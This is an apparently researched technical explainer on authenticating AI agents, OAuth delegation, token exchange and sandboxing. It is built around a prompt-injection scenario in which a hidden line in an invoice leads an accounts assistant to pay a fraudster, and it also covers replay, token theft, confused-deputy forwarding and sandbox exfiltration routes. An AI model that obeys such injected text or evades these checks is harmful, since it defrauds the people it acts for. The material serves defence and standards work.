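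A thief who copies the private key can impersonate the assistant until the certificate expires. If the theft happens at a random moment, that leaves six months on average with a one-year certificate and half an hour with a one-hour certificate. The issuer could also cancel a certificate early, but that only helps if the company notices the theft and the bank checks for cancellations, and expiry requires neither. Short-lived certificates have to be renewed automatically, though, and if the issuer is out of service for long enough, the assistant can't pay anybody.

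A bearer token works differently, because the caller only has to send it. The issuer may have signed the token so that nobody can alter it undetected, but the caller signs nothing. Anyone who finds the token in a log file can therefore use it as easily as the assistant can.

### Agents as workloads

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, July 2026) applies these techniques to agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and their colleagues work at OpenAI, AWS, Okta and three other companies, and wrote the document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, named AIMS after the Agent Identity Management System that the draft describes. The new version is still a working document,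 not a standard.

A workload is a running piece of software that does a job, such as a payroll service. Kasselman and colleagues apply the term to the program that runs the agent loop. They treat the model as a separate service that this program calls, just as it calls the bank.

This definition lets companies reuse identity systems they already have. At the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* meeting in June 2026, the draft's editors criticised a tendency to invent new "AI" protocols and argued that AI is software, so there is no need to start over. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo recalls that several IETF groups had each been approaching agents through their own technology.

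The draft requires each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier. The identifier combines a trust domain (the area in which one organisation issues identities) with a name unique within that domain. It stays the same for as long as the agent's identity exists, because access rules and audit records refer to it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which many companies already use for ordinary software, provides such identifiers.

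Some agents break the rule in practice. According to the IETF's July 2026 meeting notes, Karthik Rampalli described main agents that start sub-agents and let them use the same credentials. If the accounts assistant did this, the bank would see every request as coming from the assistant, even those from a sub-agent meant only to read invoices. Others at the meeting questioned the definition. One participant opposed adopting the draft at that stage, saying it conflated definitions. Another did not believe that all agents are workloads and gave the example of a program with only a client name and a secret.

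WIMSE and SPIFFE offer several kinds of credential:

| Credential | Form | What the caller must do | Use to a thief who copies only the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload Identity Certificate (WIMSE) or X.509-SVID (SPIFFE) | Certificate | Prove possession of the private key when connecting | None |
| Workload Identity Token (WIMSE) or WIT-SVID (SPIFFE) | Signed token containing a public key | Sign each request, or a proof that accompanies it | None |
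| JWT-SVID (SPIFFE) | Signed bearer token | Send the token | Works until it expires |

Every credential must have an expiry time, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes. If an older system accepts none of these formats, the agent can exchange its main credential for one that the system does accept.

### Issuing the credential

A newly started agent has no credential with which to prove that it deserves one. The draft handles this with a posture assessment, which evaluates the agent, its software and the environment it runs in. For the accounts assistant, the steps might be:

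1. The company's platform starts the assistant's program on a server.
2. An issuing service collects facts about it, such as which software package it came from, which server it is on and how it is configured.
3. The service compares these facts with the company's rules.
4. If they match, it issues a certificate that names the assistant and expires in an hour.
5. Before the hour is up, it repeats the assessment and issues a new certificate.

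The service can also use the result to set the credential's lifetime, which might be shorter for an agent on a less trusted machine. It might require several independent kinds of evidence from an agent that can make payments. SPIFFE systems already run this sort of check on ordinary software.

Static API keys involve no such assessment. An API key is a string that a service gives to a customer's software, which sends it with every request. Kasselman and colleagues call these keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. They are bearer credentials with no cryptographic tie to the agent, convey no identity, usually last a long time, and are awkward to replace. If three of the company's agents shared one key for the bank, the bank couldn't tell which agent had made a payment. Replacing the key after a leak would mean updating all three agents at once.

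### Keeping credentials away from the model

The draft also prohibits the language model from accessing the agent's credentials or those for its tools. Yaron Sheffer, who edits another WIMSE specification, had asked for this rule in a June 2026 review, arguing that the model is the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection. An injected prompt could cause a model with access to the private key to include it in an email.

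Bu (2026), replying to Sheffer on the working group's mailing list, proposed building the separation in a way that resembles the policy gateway. The model, or the software running it, would send a limited request to a signing component, which would hold the keys and could refuse the request.

The rule keeps the key secret, but the agent still uses the key for calls that the model proposes. If a signing component signed every proposal, a misled model could do most of what it could have done with the key itself, at least until somebody stopped the agent.

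### Mutual TLS and signed requests

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web connections. Normally only the server presents a certificate, so a customer's browser can authenticate the bank, but the bank has to ask the customer to log in. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates and prove that they have the matching private keys while setting up the connection. The bank can then attribute everything that arrives over that connection to the accounts assistant.

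This stops working when something between the assistant and the payment service ends the connection and opens another. Banks commonly put a load balancer in front of their services to spread requests across many servers. If the assistant's secure connection ends at the load balancer, the payment service receives a second connection, authenticated with the load balancer's own certificate. The payment service must then rely on the load balancer to identify the original sender.

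Signing the request itself avoids this problem because the signature travels with it. The WIMSE group has two methods. A Workload Proof Token is a small signed token that accompanies a request, with fields for the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a digest of the agent's identity token. The other method signs parts of the HTTP request directly, including a digest of its contents. The fields that Kasselman and colleagues list for the proof token don't include such a digest, so signing the request is the better fit for a payment. In simplified form, the assistant's program would sign:

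```
method:          POST
path:            /payments
contents:        digest of "£4,200 to account ending 3391"
identity token:  accounts-assistant, public key, expires 10:00
recipient:       the bank's payment service
```

A proxy that changed the account number would invalidate the signature, but it could still change anything the signature doesn't cover. Kasselman and colleagues warn that signing the path doesn't protect the name of the server. Without a signed server name or recipient, an attacker might take a request meant for the bank's test system and send it to the live one.

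At the July meeting, Sheffer presented two changes to the signed-request method. One puts the intended recipient in the signature, so that it survives when a proxy rewrites the address. The other copies a unique number from the request into the signed response. Without that number, an attacker could answer a new payment request with an old, correctly signed confirmation of a different payment. The specification was in its last round of working-group comments in August and September 2026, according to the IETF's mailing list.

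### What attestation can establish

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of what software is running in an environment, and it can form part of a posture assessment. In a typical design, protected hardware computes a digest of the program as it loads. The issuing service sends a fresh random number, and the hardware uses a key that never leaves the chip to sign both the number and the digest. The service checks the signature, which shows that the evidence came from genuine hardware, and compares the digest with that of the approved program. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing old evidence.

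The accounts assistant would still pass this test just after reading the fraudulent invoice, because the hidden line changes the text in its context, not the program that the hardware measured. If an outside provider runs the language model, evidence about the company's server also does not establish which version of the model is answering.

An assessment made when the certificate is issued can also be out of date an hour later, so Sheffer suggested allowing fresh evidence with individual messages in high-risk settings. Participants at the July meeting discussed a proposal to carry attestation evidence in the headers of each request, because evidence tied to a TLS connection stops at the first proxy, such as a load balancer. One participant objected that the evidence must be bound to the session and pointed to a known vulnerability of this kind. The proposal's presenter replied that a unique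 number already bound the evidence to the request. The objector also said that attestation had many catalogued vulnerabilities with high severity scores, and asked the group to take them into account.

Companies also need enough control over an agent to attest it. Sheffer thinks the workload model suits software that an organisation builds and runs itself, but suits agents bought or rented from other firms much less well. If the company rented its accounts assistant, it might be unable to inspect the software, install credentials in it or decide when its identity ends.

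### NIST's concept paper and what followed

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also starting from existing standards. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to show how companies can apply these standards to agents. The candidates include SPIFFE, MCP, OAuth for access, OpenID Connect for login, a standard for creating and removing accounts, and another for access rules based on attributes.

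The paper consists mostly of questions, including which facts belong in an agent's identity, whether that identity should last for one task or longer, and how to issue and revoke keys. Others concern how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and what can limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. The scope is narrower than these questions suggest, because the first project would cover agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

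Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. An August post on NIST's blog drew on them and concluded that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. By November, NIST was planning a demonstration project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. According to the concept paper, the project will eventually produce a practice guide with worked examples, so companies choosing a system in 2026 don't yet have a tested NIST design to copy.

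### Agents on the open web

The accounts assistant and the bank can agree on an issuer when the company opens its account, but agents meeting for the first time have no such opportunity. Suppose the printing firm's agent contacts the accounts assistant about an overdue invoice. The assistant has no reason to trust the printing firm's issuer and may not have the location of its public key. WIMSE's architecture does not cover how to find the key, although two participants have proposed publishing the necessary information in a standard document.

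In a public comment to NIST, the pseudonymous astral100 (2026) recommended decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. Owners can create some types of DID without permission from a central authority. A DID leads to a document listing its owner's public keys, which anyone can use to verify the owner's signatures. astral100 cites the AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky, as a working example of agent identity on an open network.

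A DID would let the accounts assistant recognise the agent it dealt with last month, even if the printing firm had moved it to another hosting company. But a fraudster can create a DID just as easily and put the printing firm's name on it. Somebody still has to connect the DID to the real firm, perhaps by recording it in the supplier database after a phone call. DIDs remove the need for a shared issuer, but the assistant still needs a reason to trust the other party. In the comment, astral100 calls the enterprise standards well founded for their purpose and presents DIDs as a complement to them.

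*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton and Campbell, 2026), whose co-authors include an OpenAI employee, proposes a compromise. A platform that hosts many agents signs a statement naming one of them, and the agent exchanges it with an outside service for an access token. An administrator sets up the service once to trust the platform, instead of registering every agent. The platform never reuses an agent's identifier, so a new agent cannot inherit the permissions of a deleted one. Carleton's first version, from August 2026, presented the method as an application of AIMS. The method could ease Sheffer's problem with rented agents, since the vendor's platform would vouch for them, but the bank would then depend on the vendor's honesty and security.

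Other proposals change how agents obtain permission. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares AIMS with two independent designs, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's version has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth.

The case for new schemes is strongest where no company controls both the agent and the service it calls, and NIST has left most of these cases out of its first project. In these cases it also matters what identifying agents means for the people they act for, a question Flanagan (2026) asks in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* A permanent identifier helps a bank audit a company's payments, but if a personal shopping agent had one, every shop it visited could link those visits to the same customer.

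### Forged, replayed and stolen credentials

Suppose a fraudster forges an identity token for "accounts-assistant" and signs it with their own key. The bank checks the signature with the issuer's public key, the check fails, and the bank rejects the request. Signatures are most effective against this kind of attack. It can succeed only if the bank makes a mistake, such as using software that reads the name in the token without checking the signature.

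In a replay, the attacker copies a genuine token or request and sends it again. A copied bearer token works for any request it covers until it expires. A copied signed request is much less useful, because the attacker can't change the payee or the amount. But sending the £4,200 request twice could still pay the printing firm twice. Kasselman and colleagues warn that signing messages doesn't by itself prevent replay, and list remedies that include short lifetimes, named recipients and unique numbers.

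The unique numbers help only if the bank stores them. If each request is valid for two minutes and the bank receives 200 a second, it must keep the latest 24,000 numbers and reject any repeat. All its servers need to share the list, or an attacker could send a copied request to a server that hasn't received the original.

A stolen private key is more serious because the thief can sign new requests. The thief can choose a new account, amount and unique number each time, and every signature will be valid. The bank cannot tell from the request that the thief sent it.

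Short certificate lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. SPIFFE issues a new key with each credential, so a thief who has copied one key to another computer loses access when that key's certificate expires. A posture assessment should prevent that computer from getting a replacement. But if the thief still controls the company's own server, the server may pass the assessment and get the next certificate as usual. Keeping the key in protected hardware makes it harder to copy, but an intruder on the server may still be able to use the hardware to sign. A thief can also make a bank payment within an hour, or even a minute, so limits on payees and amounts matter as much here as the certificate's lifetime.

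### A hijacked agent with a valid key

The hidden line in the fraudulent invoice causes the model to propose a £4,200 payment to the account ending in 7720. If nothing checks the payee, the assistant's program signs the request with its own private key and sends it to the bank, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a token, replay a message or steal a key.

The certificate is current, the unique number is new, and the server has passed its posture assessment. The signature covers the account number, so the bank can be confident that nobody changed it on the way. The money still goes to the fraudster, because the account number was already the fraudster's when it was signed.

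Identity is still useful after an agent has acted. The draft requires tamper-evident records of which agent acted, for whom, on what resource and with what decision. SpruceID, an identity company, argued in its response to NIST that cryptographic attribution traces each action to a responsible party, even after a successful injection. But it is easier to trace an action than to notice that it was wrong. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes compromised agents that approve payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs.

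Before the payment, authorisation depends on reliably identifying the agent. A rule that the accounts assistant may pay only accounts on file is useless if any program can claim to be the accounts assistant. With Bu's arrangement, the signing component would apply that rule and refuse to sign the payment.

The bank could apply a similar rule if the company gave it a list of approved payees. Sheffer notes that a service can sometimes make this kind of decision from a verified workload identity, without any further token. But the assistant's signature identifies only the assistant, so the bank can't tell from it which employee asked for the payment, or whether anyone did.

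## Acting on a user's behalf: delegated authority

The assistant's request has to identify both the employee and the assistant, and show what the employee has allowed, so that the bank knows who wanted the payment. Delegation means that a user or system gives an agent limited authority to act on their behalf. The agent uses some of the user's rights but keeps its own identity.

### Delegation and impersonation

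The employee could instead give the assistant their bank password. The assistant could then do everything the employee can, and the bank would see an ordinary login. This is a crude form of impersonation, which *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines as one party having another's rights in some setting and being indistinguishable from them there. Under delegation, the service knows that the agent is a separate party representing the user.

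If the assistant impersonates the employee, the bank can't set a lower payment limit for it, and the bank's records will show the employee paying the fraudster. The employee can't revoke the assistant's access without changing the password. An impersonation token can limit the damage by granting few rights for a short time, but the bank still can't tell that the assistant acted.

### One OAuth grant

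OAuth 2.0 is the framework behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. Kasselman and colleagues recommend it for agents too. It relies on an authorisation server, which asks the user for consent and issues access tokens, the credentials that let an agent use a service. For the accounts assistant, the process works like this:

1. The assistant's program sends the employee's browser to the bank's authorisation server, with a list of the rights it wants.
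2. The employee logs in to the bank, preferably with a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey. The bank shows the requested rights and the employee approves them.
3. The authorisation server returns a code to the program through the browser.
4. The program sends the code back directly, authenticates itself with its own credential, and receives an access token.
5. The program attaches the token to each request it makes to the bank's payment service.

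The assistant never handles the employee's password. In simplified form, the token contains:

```
issuer (iss):        the bank's authorisation server
user (sub):          employee-214
agent (client_id):   accounts-assistant
audience (aud):      the bank's payment service
scope:               payees.read payments.create
expires (exp):       09:10
token ID (jti):      7f3a
```

The scope lists the rights the employee approved, and the audience is the service that may accept the token. The payment service checks the issuer's signature, the audience and the expiry time, then uses the two identities and the scope to decide whether to allow the request. It can also apply its own rules, such as a lower limit for payments by agents.

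If the work lasts past 9:10, the program can use a second credential, called a refresh token, to obtain new access tokens without asking the employee again. The employee can end the arrangement early by revoking the grant at the authorisation server, which then stops issuing tokens.

Not every agent acts for a user. For example, an overnight job that downloads bank statements can obtain a token on its own behalf, and that token doesn't identify an employee.

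While handling an invoice, an assistant may need a right that the employee hasn't granted. Kasselman and colleagues say the authorisation server must then obtain the employee's approval itself, for example through a notification on their phone. They don't accept a click in the assistant's own interface as authorisation. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for such notifications isn't well suited to requests that arise midway through a task.

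### Exchanging one token for another

Before paying the printing firm, the assistant might ask a second agent, a duplicate checker, whether the company has already paid the invoice. The checker needs permission to view past payments but not to make new ones.

Token exchange lets the checker obtain its own token. The assistant first gets a token whose audience is the checker and which only permits viewing payments to the printing firm. The checker presents this token to the authorisation server, along with proof of its own identity. The server then issues the checker a bank token that names the employee as the user and the checker as the current actor. A "may_act" field in the first token can identify which agents are eligible to be the actor.

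The example assumes that the company has registered all its agents with the bank's authorisation server. When the checker belongs to an organisation with a different authorisation server, Kasselman and colleagues recommend an extra exchange, in which the bank's server issues a signed statement that the other server accepts.

Jones and colleagues' standard defines how to make such an exchange but leaves the limits on the new token to whoever runs the authorisation server. It doesn't require the checker's rights to be narrower than the assistant's. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft proposal to the IETF, adds that requirement and ties each token to the receiving agent's own key so that another agent can't use it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that cryptographic limits can stop later delegations from expanding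 the original scope, but that a model may choose that scope.

### A three-step chain

Suppose the checker passes part of its job to a third agent, which reads statements. The employee's authority then passes through three steps:

| Party | Rights at the bank | Token lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | View all accounts, add payees, pay anyone up to £10,000 | None, because the employee logs in |
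| Accounts assistant | View the current account, pay approved payees up to £5,000 | 10 minutes |
| Duplicate checker | View the past year's payments to the printing firm | 5 minutes |
| Statement reader | View the past 30 days' payments to the printing firm | 1 minute |

If R₀ is the set of actions that the employee may take and R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the sets for the three agents, then R₃ ⊆ R₂ ⊆ R₁ ⊆ R₀. Hidden text in a statement might mislead the statement reader, but that agent can't use its token to make a payment or view payments to anyone else. The statement reader can still mislead the assistant, for example by reporting that the company hasn't paid an invoice when it has.

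The statement reader's token contains the history of the delegation:

```
user:                    employee-214
audience:                the bank's statement service
right:                   view payments to the printing firm, past 30 days
current actor:           statement-reader
  previous actor:        duplicate-checker
    previous actor:      accounts-assistant
```

Jones and colleagues allow the bank to consider only the current actor and the token's main fields when it decides on access. The token lists previous actors for information only. If the bank distrusts the duplicate checker, its authorisation server has to refuse the exchange, because the statement service isn't supposed to reject a token over a previous actor.

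Narrowing rights at each step doesn't limit how many agents receive them. McGuinness's draft lets an approver set a maximum delegation depth for each right, but if every agent delegates to ten others, a maximum of two still allows 110 delegates. An approver can also restrict which agents are eligible and cap the number of tokens.

Spending limits have a similar problem. If the assistant gives three payment agents a limit of £5,000 each, none has more authority than the assistant, but together they can spend £15,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves each payment against a shared limit before issuing a single-use credential. The protocol checks agents against the same record of authority that the organisation uses for its human staff.

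### Why an agent shouldn't forward its token

The assistant could avoid these exchanges by sending its own bank token to the duplicate checker. The checker could then pay approved payees up to £5,000, although its job is only to look at past payments. If it followed a hidden instruction in an old invoice to pay one of those payees, the bank would receive a valid token naming the employee and the assistant, and couldn't tell that the assistant hadn't made the request. The checker would be a confused deputy, using the assistant's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the invoice.

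Kasselman and colleagues call it an antipattern for a tool to forward a token it has received, because forwarding makes it easier to steal credentials and attack other services. A service should reject a forwarded token if it is not the token's audience, meaning the service the token was issued for. For instance, if the assistant sends a currency converter a token meant only for the converter, and the converter forwards it to the bank, the bank should reject it.

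An audience check wouldn't protect the bank from the duplicate checker, because the assistant's token was meant for the bank. The bank could stop the misuse if the token also required the sender to prove it holds the assistant's private key, which the checker doesn't have. If a token has both the converter and the bank as audiences, a dishonest converter can use it to make payments, unless the token is tied to a key.

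### Tokens for a single transaction

The bank may pass a payment request through several internal services, such as a gateway, a fraud check and a ledger. If each one passes on the assistant's access token, an intruder who finds the token in a log file could use it to start another payment. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes replacing the access token with a signed token that describes one transaction and works only inside the bank's own trust domain.

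For the printing firm's invoice, the gateway would exchange the access token for a transaction token containing the employee's identity, the amount (£4,200), the account ending in 3391 and a unique transaction number. The other services would use the same token to authorise their part of the work. A compromised fraud-check service couldn't change the account or raise the amount without invalidating the token's signature. The draft recommends token lifetimes of minutes or less, and its example token lasts six minutes.

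Like a signed request, a transaction token would preserve the fraudster's account number as reliably as the right one. According to the IETF's status page for the transaction token draft, the working group has reached consensus on it and aims to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026.

In *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, Raut (2026) adapts the idea to several agents working on one transaction. At each handover, the token service issues a replacement token and updates a field describing the agent, but leaves the user and actor fields unchanged. In ordinary token exchange, the actor field identifies the agent currently acting, so a service that expects this could attribute the last agent's action to the first. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent delegation relationships across different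 kinds of token.

### The argument for authenticated delegation

An early and detailed case for building on OAuth came from South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Useful agents need access to accounts, private data and ways to pay. Searching the web requires nobody's permission, but reading a calendar or buying a flight does.
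2. Prompts can't reliably limit this access. Developers can block particular tools or websites, but the services the agent calls don't learn about those limits.
3. A service therefore needs to know that an AI agent is calling, which person it represents, and what that person has allowed.
4. It needs proof of these facts. Otherwise a malicious agent could claim to represent a hospital and submit fraudulent claims to an insurer's agent.
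5. OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in, already provide much of the necessary machinery and are in wide use.

They conclude that developers should extend these standards to cover agents. Their design has three linked tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and gives details such as its capabilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two, for example by including their digests, and can state the agent's task, its permissions and an expiry time. In the OAuth grant described above, the bank's authorisation server signs the token after the employee consents. A token signed by the employee would be more direct evidence of what they agreed to, but every employee would need a signing key.

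The results of *Prompts Don't Protect* support the second premise. The fifth is easier to dispute, and South and colleagues discuss several drawbacks. Users may have to sign in separately for each service, and a central login provider could track which services each person's agent visits. They suggest that digital credentials that people hold and present themselves might be simpler and more private, but these lack OpenID Connect's established software for renewing and revoking access.

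Even a verified scope may be too coarse. The scope "payments.create", for example, permits a payment to a fraudster as well as one to a printing firm. Newer OAuth tokens can express more detail, such as a maximum amount, and South and colleagues recommend precise rules about which resources an agent may use. It's fairly easy to list accounts or folders in such rules, but harder to describe an open-ended task.

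South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the user's instructions into rules for the user to review. If the user writes that the agent may use a project's folders but not the financial ones, the model would list the folders by name. But the user might miss a mistake in a long list, and an attacker could try to manipulate the model that writes it. South and colleagues left it to future work to test how reliable these translations are.

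Consent also means little if users don't read what they approve. An OAuth grant can cover many actions, so users see fewer requests than if they approved each action separately. But each approval gives the agent more authority, and the employee has to judge it before knowing what the invoices contain. The experiment in which most Claude Code testers failed to reject a dangerous command gives reason to doubt that users who click to approve have made an informed decision, although it tested single commands and didn't measure how carefully people read OAuth consent screens.

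A valid grant also doesn't show that a particular payment serves the employee's purpose. The employee may have allowed the assistant to make payments of up to £5,000 to pay genuine invoices, but a fraudulent payment of £4,200 is also within that limit.

### Connecting the grant to a task

Kasselman and colleagues use the term "agent mission" for the task an agent receives, usually in ordinary language. They expect the agent to work out which resources the mission requires before it asks for access. But their draft leaves the method of turning a mission into permissions out of scope.

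McGuinness's draft fills part of this gap. The agent submits a structured description of the task, and the authorisation server turns it into a specific set of rights. Once a person approves these rights, the server creates a lasting record called a Mission. Each access token contains the Mission's identifier and a digest of the approved rights. The server stops issuing tokens for the Mission once it expires or someone revokes it.

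In the draft's main example, an agent must reconcile invoices from the third quarter. It may read invoices issued between July and September and write accounting entries of up to $500. When it delegates to another agent, tool-runner-7, that agent receives only read access, because the approved rights don't allow anyone to delegate write access.

The accounts assistant's Mission could be to pay the morning's invoices, with the right to pay only accounts on file. The hidden line couldn't expand that right, because any expansion would need new approval. The draft's standard constraints cover things such as amounts and dates but not bank accounts, so the company and the bank would have to define a constraint on accounts themselves. A bank that didn't understand the constraint would have to refuse the request.

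But once the server has issued a token, the draft has no check on whether a particular action serves the task. If a real supplier sent a bill for work it hadn't done, the approved rights would still allow the agent to pay it. The draft also can't express a rule that an agent may read secrets and write documents but must not put secrets in the documents. McGuinness leaves such checks to separate systems that examine each action.

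*IETF's AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft of one of the designs called AAuth, has the agent propose a mission in ordinary language. A server acting for the user then gives each access request, along with the mission and the agent's history, to a person or an AI to judge. This could catch actions that fixed rules miss, but frequent requests could tire a person, and hidden text could mislead an AI.

McGuinness has also published a case against the Mission design, arguing that it may require too much of the authorisation server and confuse governance with the protocol that carries tokens. *From Scopes To Intent*, a presentation by Okta employees Hingnikar and Aguiar, states that inferring a user's intent is an unsolved problem. It quotes McGuinness's advice to start with containment for agents whose steps nobody can predict, and to treat missions "more as a governance record than as a safety guarantee".

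### Tracing a payment to a person

If the assistant tries to pay the fraudster, investigators will want to know who gave it the authority and what happened at each step. Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum that an audit log must record. For this payment, the entries might be:

| Required information | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | accounts-assistant |
| User or system it acted for | employee-214 |
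| Resource or tool | The bank's payment service |
| Action and decision | Pay £4,200 to the account ending in 7720; denied |
| Time and request number | 09:04:12, request 8815 |
| Risk information that influenced the decision | The assistant's server had passed its latest assessment |
| Any revocation or other response, with its cause | Grant revoked at 09:05 after the denied payment |

The request number links this entry to those of other services, so an investigator can trace the payment from the assistant to the bank. Services should log the token's identifier or a digest instead of the token itself.

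A log entry naming employee-214 shows whose authority the assistant used, but the employee may have asked only for invoices to be paid and never seen the account number. To find out where the number came from, the company also needs the original email, the model's output and a record of each tool call. If an overnight job's token names no user, the company needs a separate record of who is responsible for the agent.

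Logs can also attribute actions to the wrong agent. In McGuinness's draft, the "client_id" field always names the agent that the user originally approved, while the actor field names the one making the request. A service that logs only "client_id" would record the statement reader's actions as the assistant's. The Mission record adds an identifier for the approval and the person who approved the rights, who may not be the person the agent acts for.

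Identifying the responsible person doesn't settle who is liable. South and colleagues discuss apparent authority, a legal doctrine under which a company can be responsible for an agent's actions if an outsider reasonably believed that the company had authorised them. How this doctrine will apply to AI agents is uncertain. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot and lost, because the chatbot was part of the airline's digital service. A verifiable delegation could reduce disputes by showing an outsider, such as a bank, exactly what the company had allowed the agent to do.

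### Withdrawing consent during a task

Suppose the assistant receives its token at 9:00 and schedules a payment at 9:01. The employee notices something odd and revokes the grant at 9:03. The authorisation server stops issuing new tokens, but the existing one remains valid until 9:10. If the payment service checks only the token, the assistant can keep making payments for another seven minutes.

The bank can close this gap by checking the token with the authorisation server on every request. This adds a step to every payment, and the bank has to decide what to do when the server doesn't respond. Services can also subscribe to revocation notices. Kasselman and colleagues require a service that receives one to stop, without undue delay, using the affected tokens and any earlier decisions based on them.

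Tokens that other agents obtained through an exchange may keep working too. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't link the new token to the old one, so revoking the assistant's token doesn't automatically revoke the duplicate checker's. A transaction token can also outlast the access token it was based on. If the bank's gateway obtained a six-minute transaction token just before 9:10, the bank's internal services could still be completing that payment just before 9:16.

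Revocation can remove too much access when several people share an agent. If two employees have authorised the duplicate checker and one withdraws consent, it should still work for the other. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that records delegations as a graph and removes one link at a time. A shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent chain of authorisation to it remains valid.

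None of these methods cancels the payment the assistant scheduled at 9:01. Revoking the grant also removes the assistant's authority to cancel that payment, so the employee has to log in to the bank and cancel it before the money leaves.

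## Sandboxes for tools and code

Tokens and policy gateways limit what the accounts assistant can ask other systems to do, but they have less effect on code the assistant runs itself. If the employee asks it to compare 300 invoices with a bank statement, the assistant will probably write a short script and run it on the company's server. The script needs no token to open a file on that server, and the tool call that starts it may not list the files it will open. If hidden text in an invoice influences the script, the script could copy the payroll folder to a stranger's website while making the comparison.

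A sandbox limits what running code can reach, while access control determines whether a particular request is permitted. If the sandbox contains only the invoices and the statement, the script can't open the payroll folder. The sandbox wouldn't stop the fraudulent £4,200 payment, though, because the assistant must be able to reach the bank.

Many sandboxes use the operating system's file permissions, which are a form of access control. Sandboxing differs in practice because developers can set the limits without predicting what the script will do.

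### Five kinds of isolation

The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much of the host computer's kernel untrusted code can use. The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs open files and network connections by making requests to the kernel, called system calls. A hostile program can use these calls to exploit a flaw in the kernel and take control of the whole computer.

Under operating-system restrictions, the script runs as an ordinary program, but the kernel blocks some of its system calls. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and bubblewrap and seccomp do it on Linux. The script starts almost immediately and can work on the user's real files.

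A container gives a program its own files and a separate view of processes and the network. Containers are convenient for packaging software, but containers on the same computer normally share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code escape from any of them.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This user-space kernel runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts system calls, handles most of them itself, and makes a much smaller range of calls to the host. A flaw in some rarely used part of the host's kernel is then harder to reach. The extra step slows programs that make many system calls, and some software needs features that gVisor lacks.

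A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. Amazon designed Firecracker to run small virtual machines for many customers on one server. Each can start in about an eighth of a second and needs about 5 MB of memory beyond what its own system uses. Firecracker simulates very few devices, which leaves fewer places for flaws. Code that takes over the kernel inside the machine must still exploit another flaw to reach the host.

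Unlike sandboxes, hardware enclaves protect code from the host. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the server's operator can't read it, and attestation lets an outsider check which software the enclave is running. If the company rented its server, an enclave could hide supplier records from the hosting firm, but it wouldn't stop a misled script inside the enclave from uploading them.

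| Method | What the code shares with the host | What it protects | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Kernel, and usually files and programs | The host's other files and its network | Detailed rules for each operating system |
| Container | Kernel | The host's files and processes | Weak protection against kernel flaws |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A small part of the kernel's functions | The host, including much of its kernel | Slower system calls, some incompatible software |
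| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Processor and virtualisation software | The host and its kernel | Memory for a second system, moving files in and out |
| Hardware enclave | Processor, and the host's scheduling and storage | The code and its data, from the host | Special processors, slower memory, leaks through timing and similar clues |

A company that runs strangers' code should usually run it in a virtual machine. The choice is harder for an agent on somebody's laptop, because the agent's usefulness depends largely on access to that person's files and programs.

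### Limits on files and on the network

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced a sandbox for the coding agent Claude Code, argues that a sandbox must restrict both file access and network connections. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out SSH keys, the private keys programmers use to log in to other computers. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access, for example by altering a start-up script that the user's computer later runs outside the sandbox.

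The invoice comparison needs two folders, one output file and no network. If the script also had to look up exchange rates, the company could let it out through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox:

1. The sandbox blocks all direct network connections and leaves one channel, which leads to the proxy.
2. The script asks the proxy to connect it to the exchange-rate site.
3. The proxy looks for the site's name on an allow-list, a list of permitted destinations.
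4. If the name is there, the proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions. Otherwise it refuses or asks the user.

The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, or a script inside could change the list. The proxy should also look up the site's IP address itself, because a script that can make its own DNS lookups can send data out in the names it looks up, even if it can't connect to anything else.

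On an encrypted connection, the proxy can normally check the name of the site but not what the script sends there. A company can have the proxy decrypt and inspect the traffic, but the programs in the sandbox must then accept the proxy's certificates, and an intruder who breaks into the proxy could read all the traffic it decrypts.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

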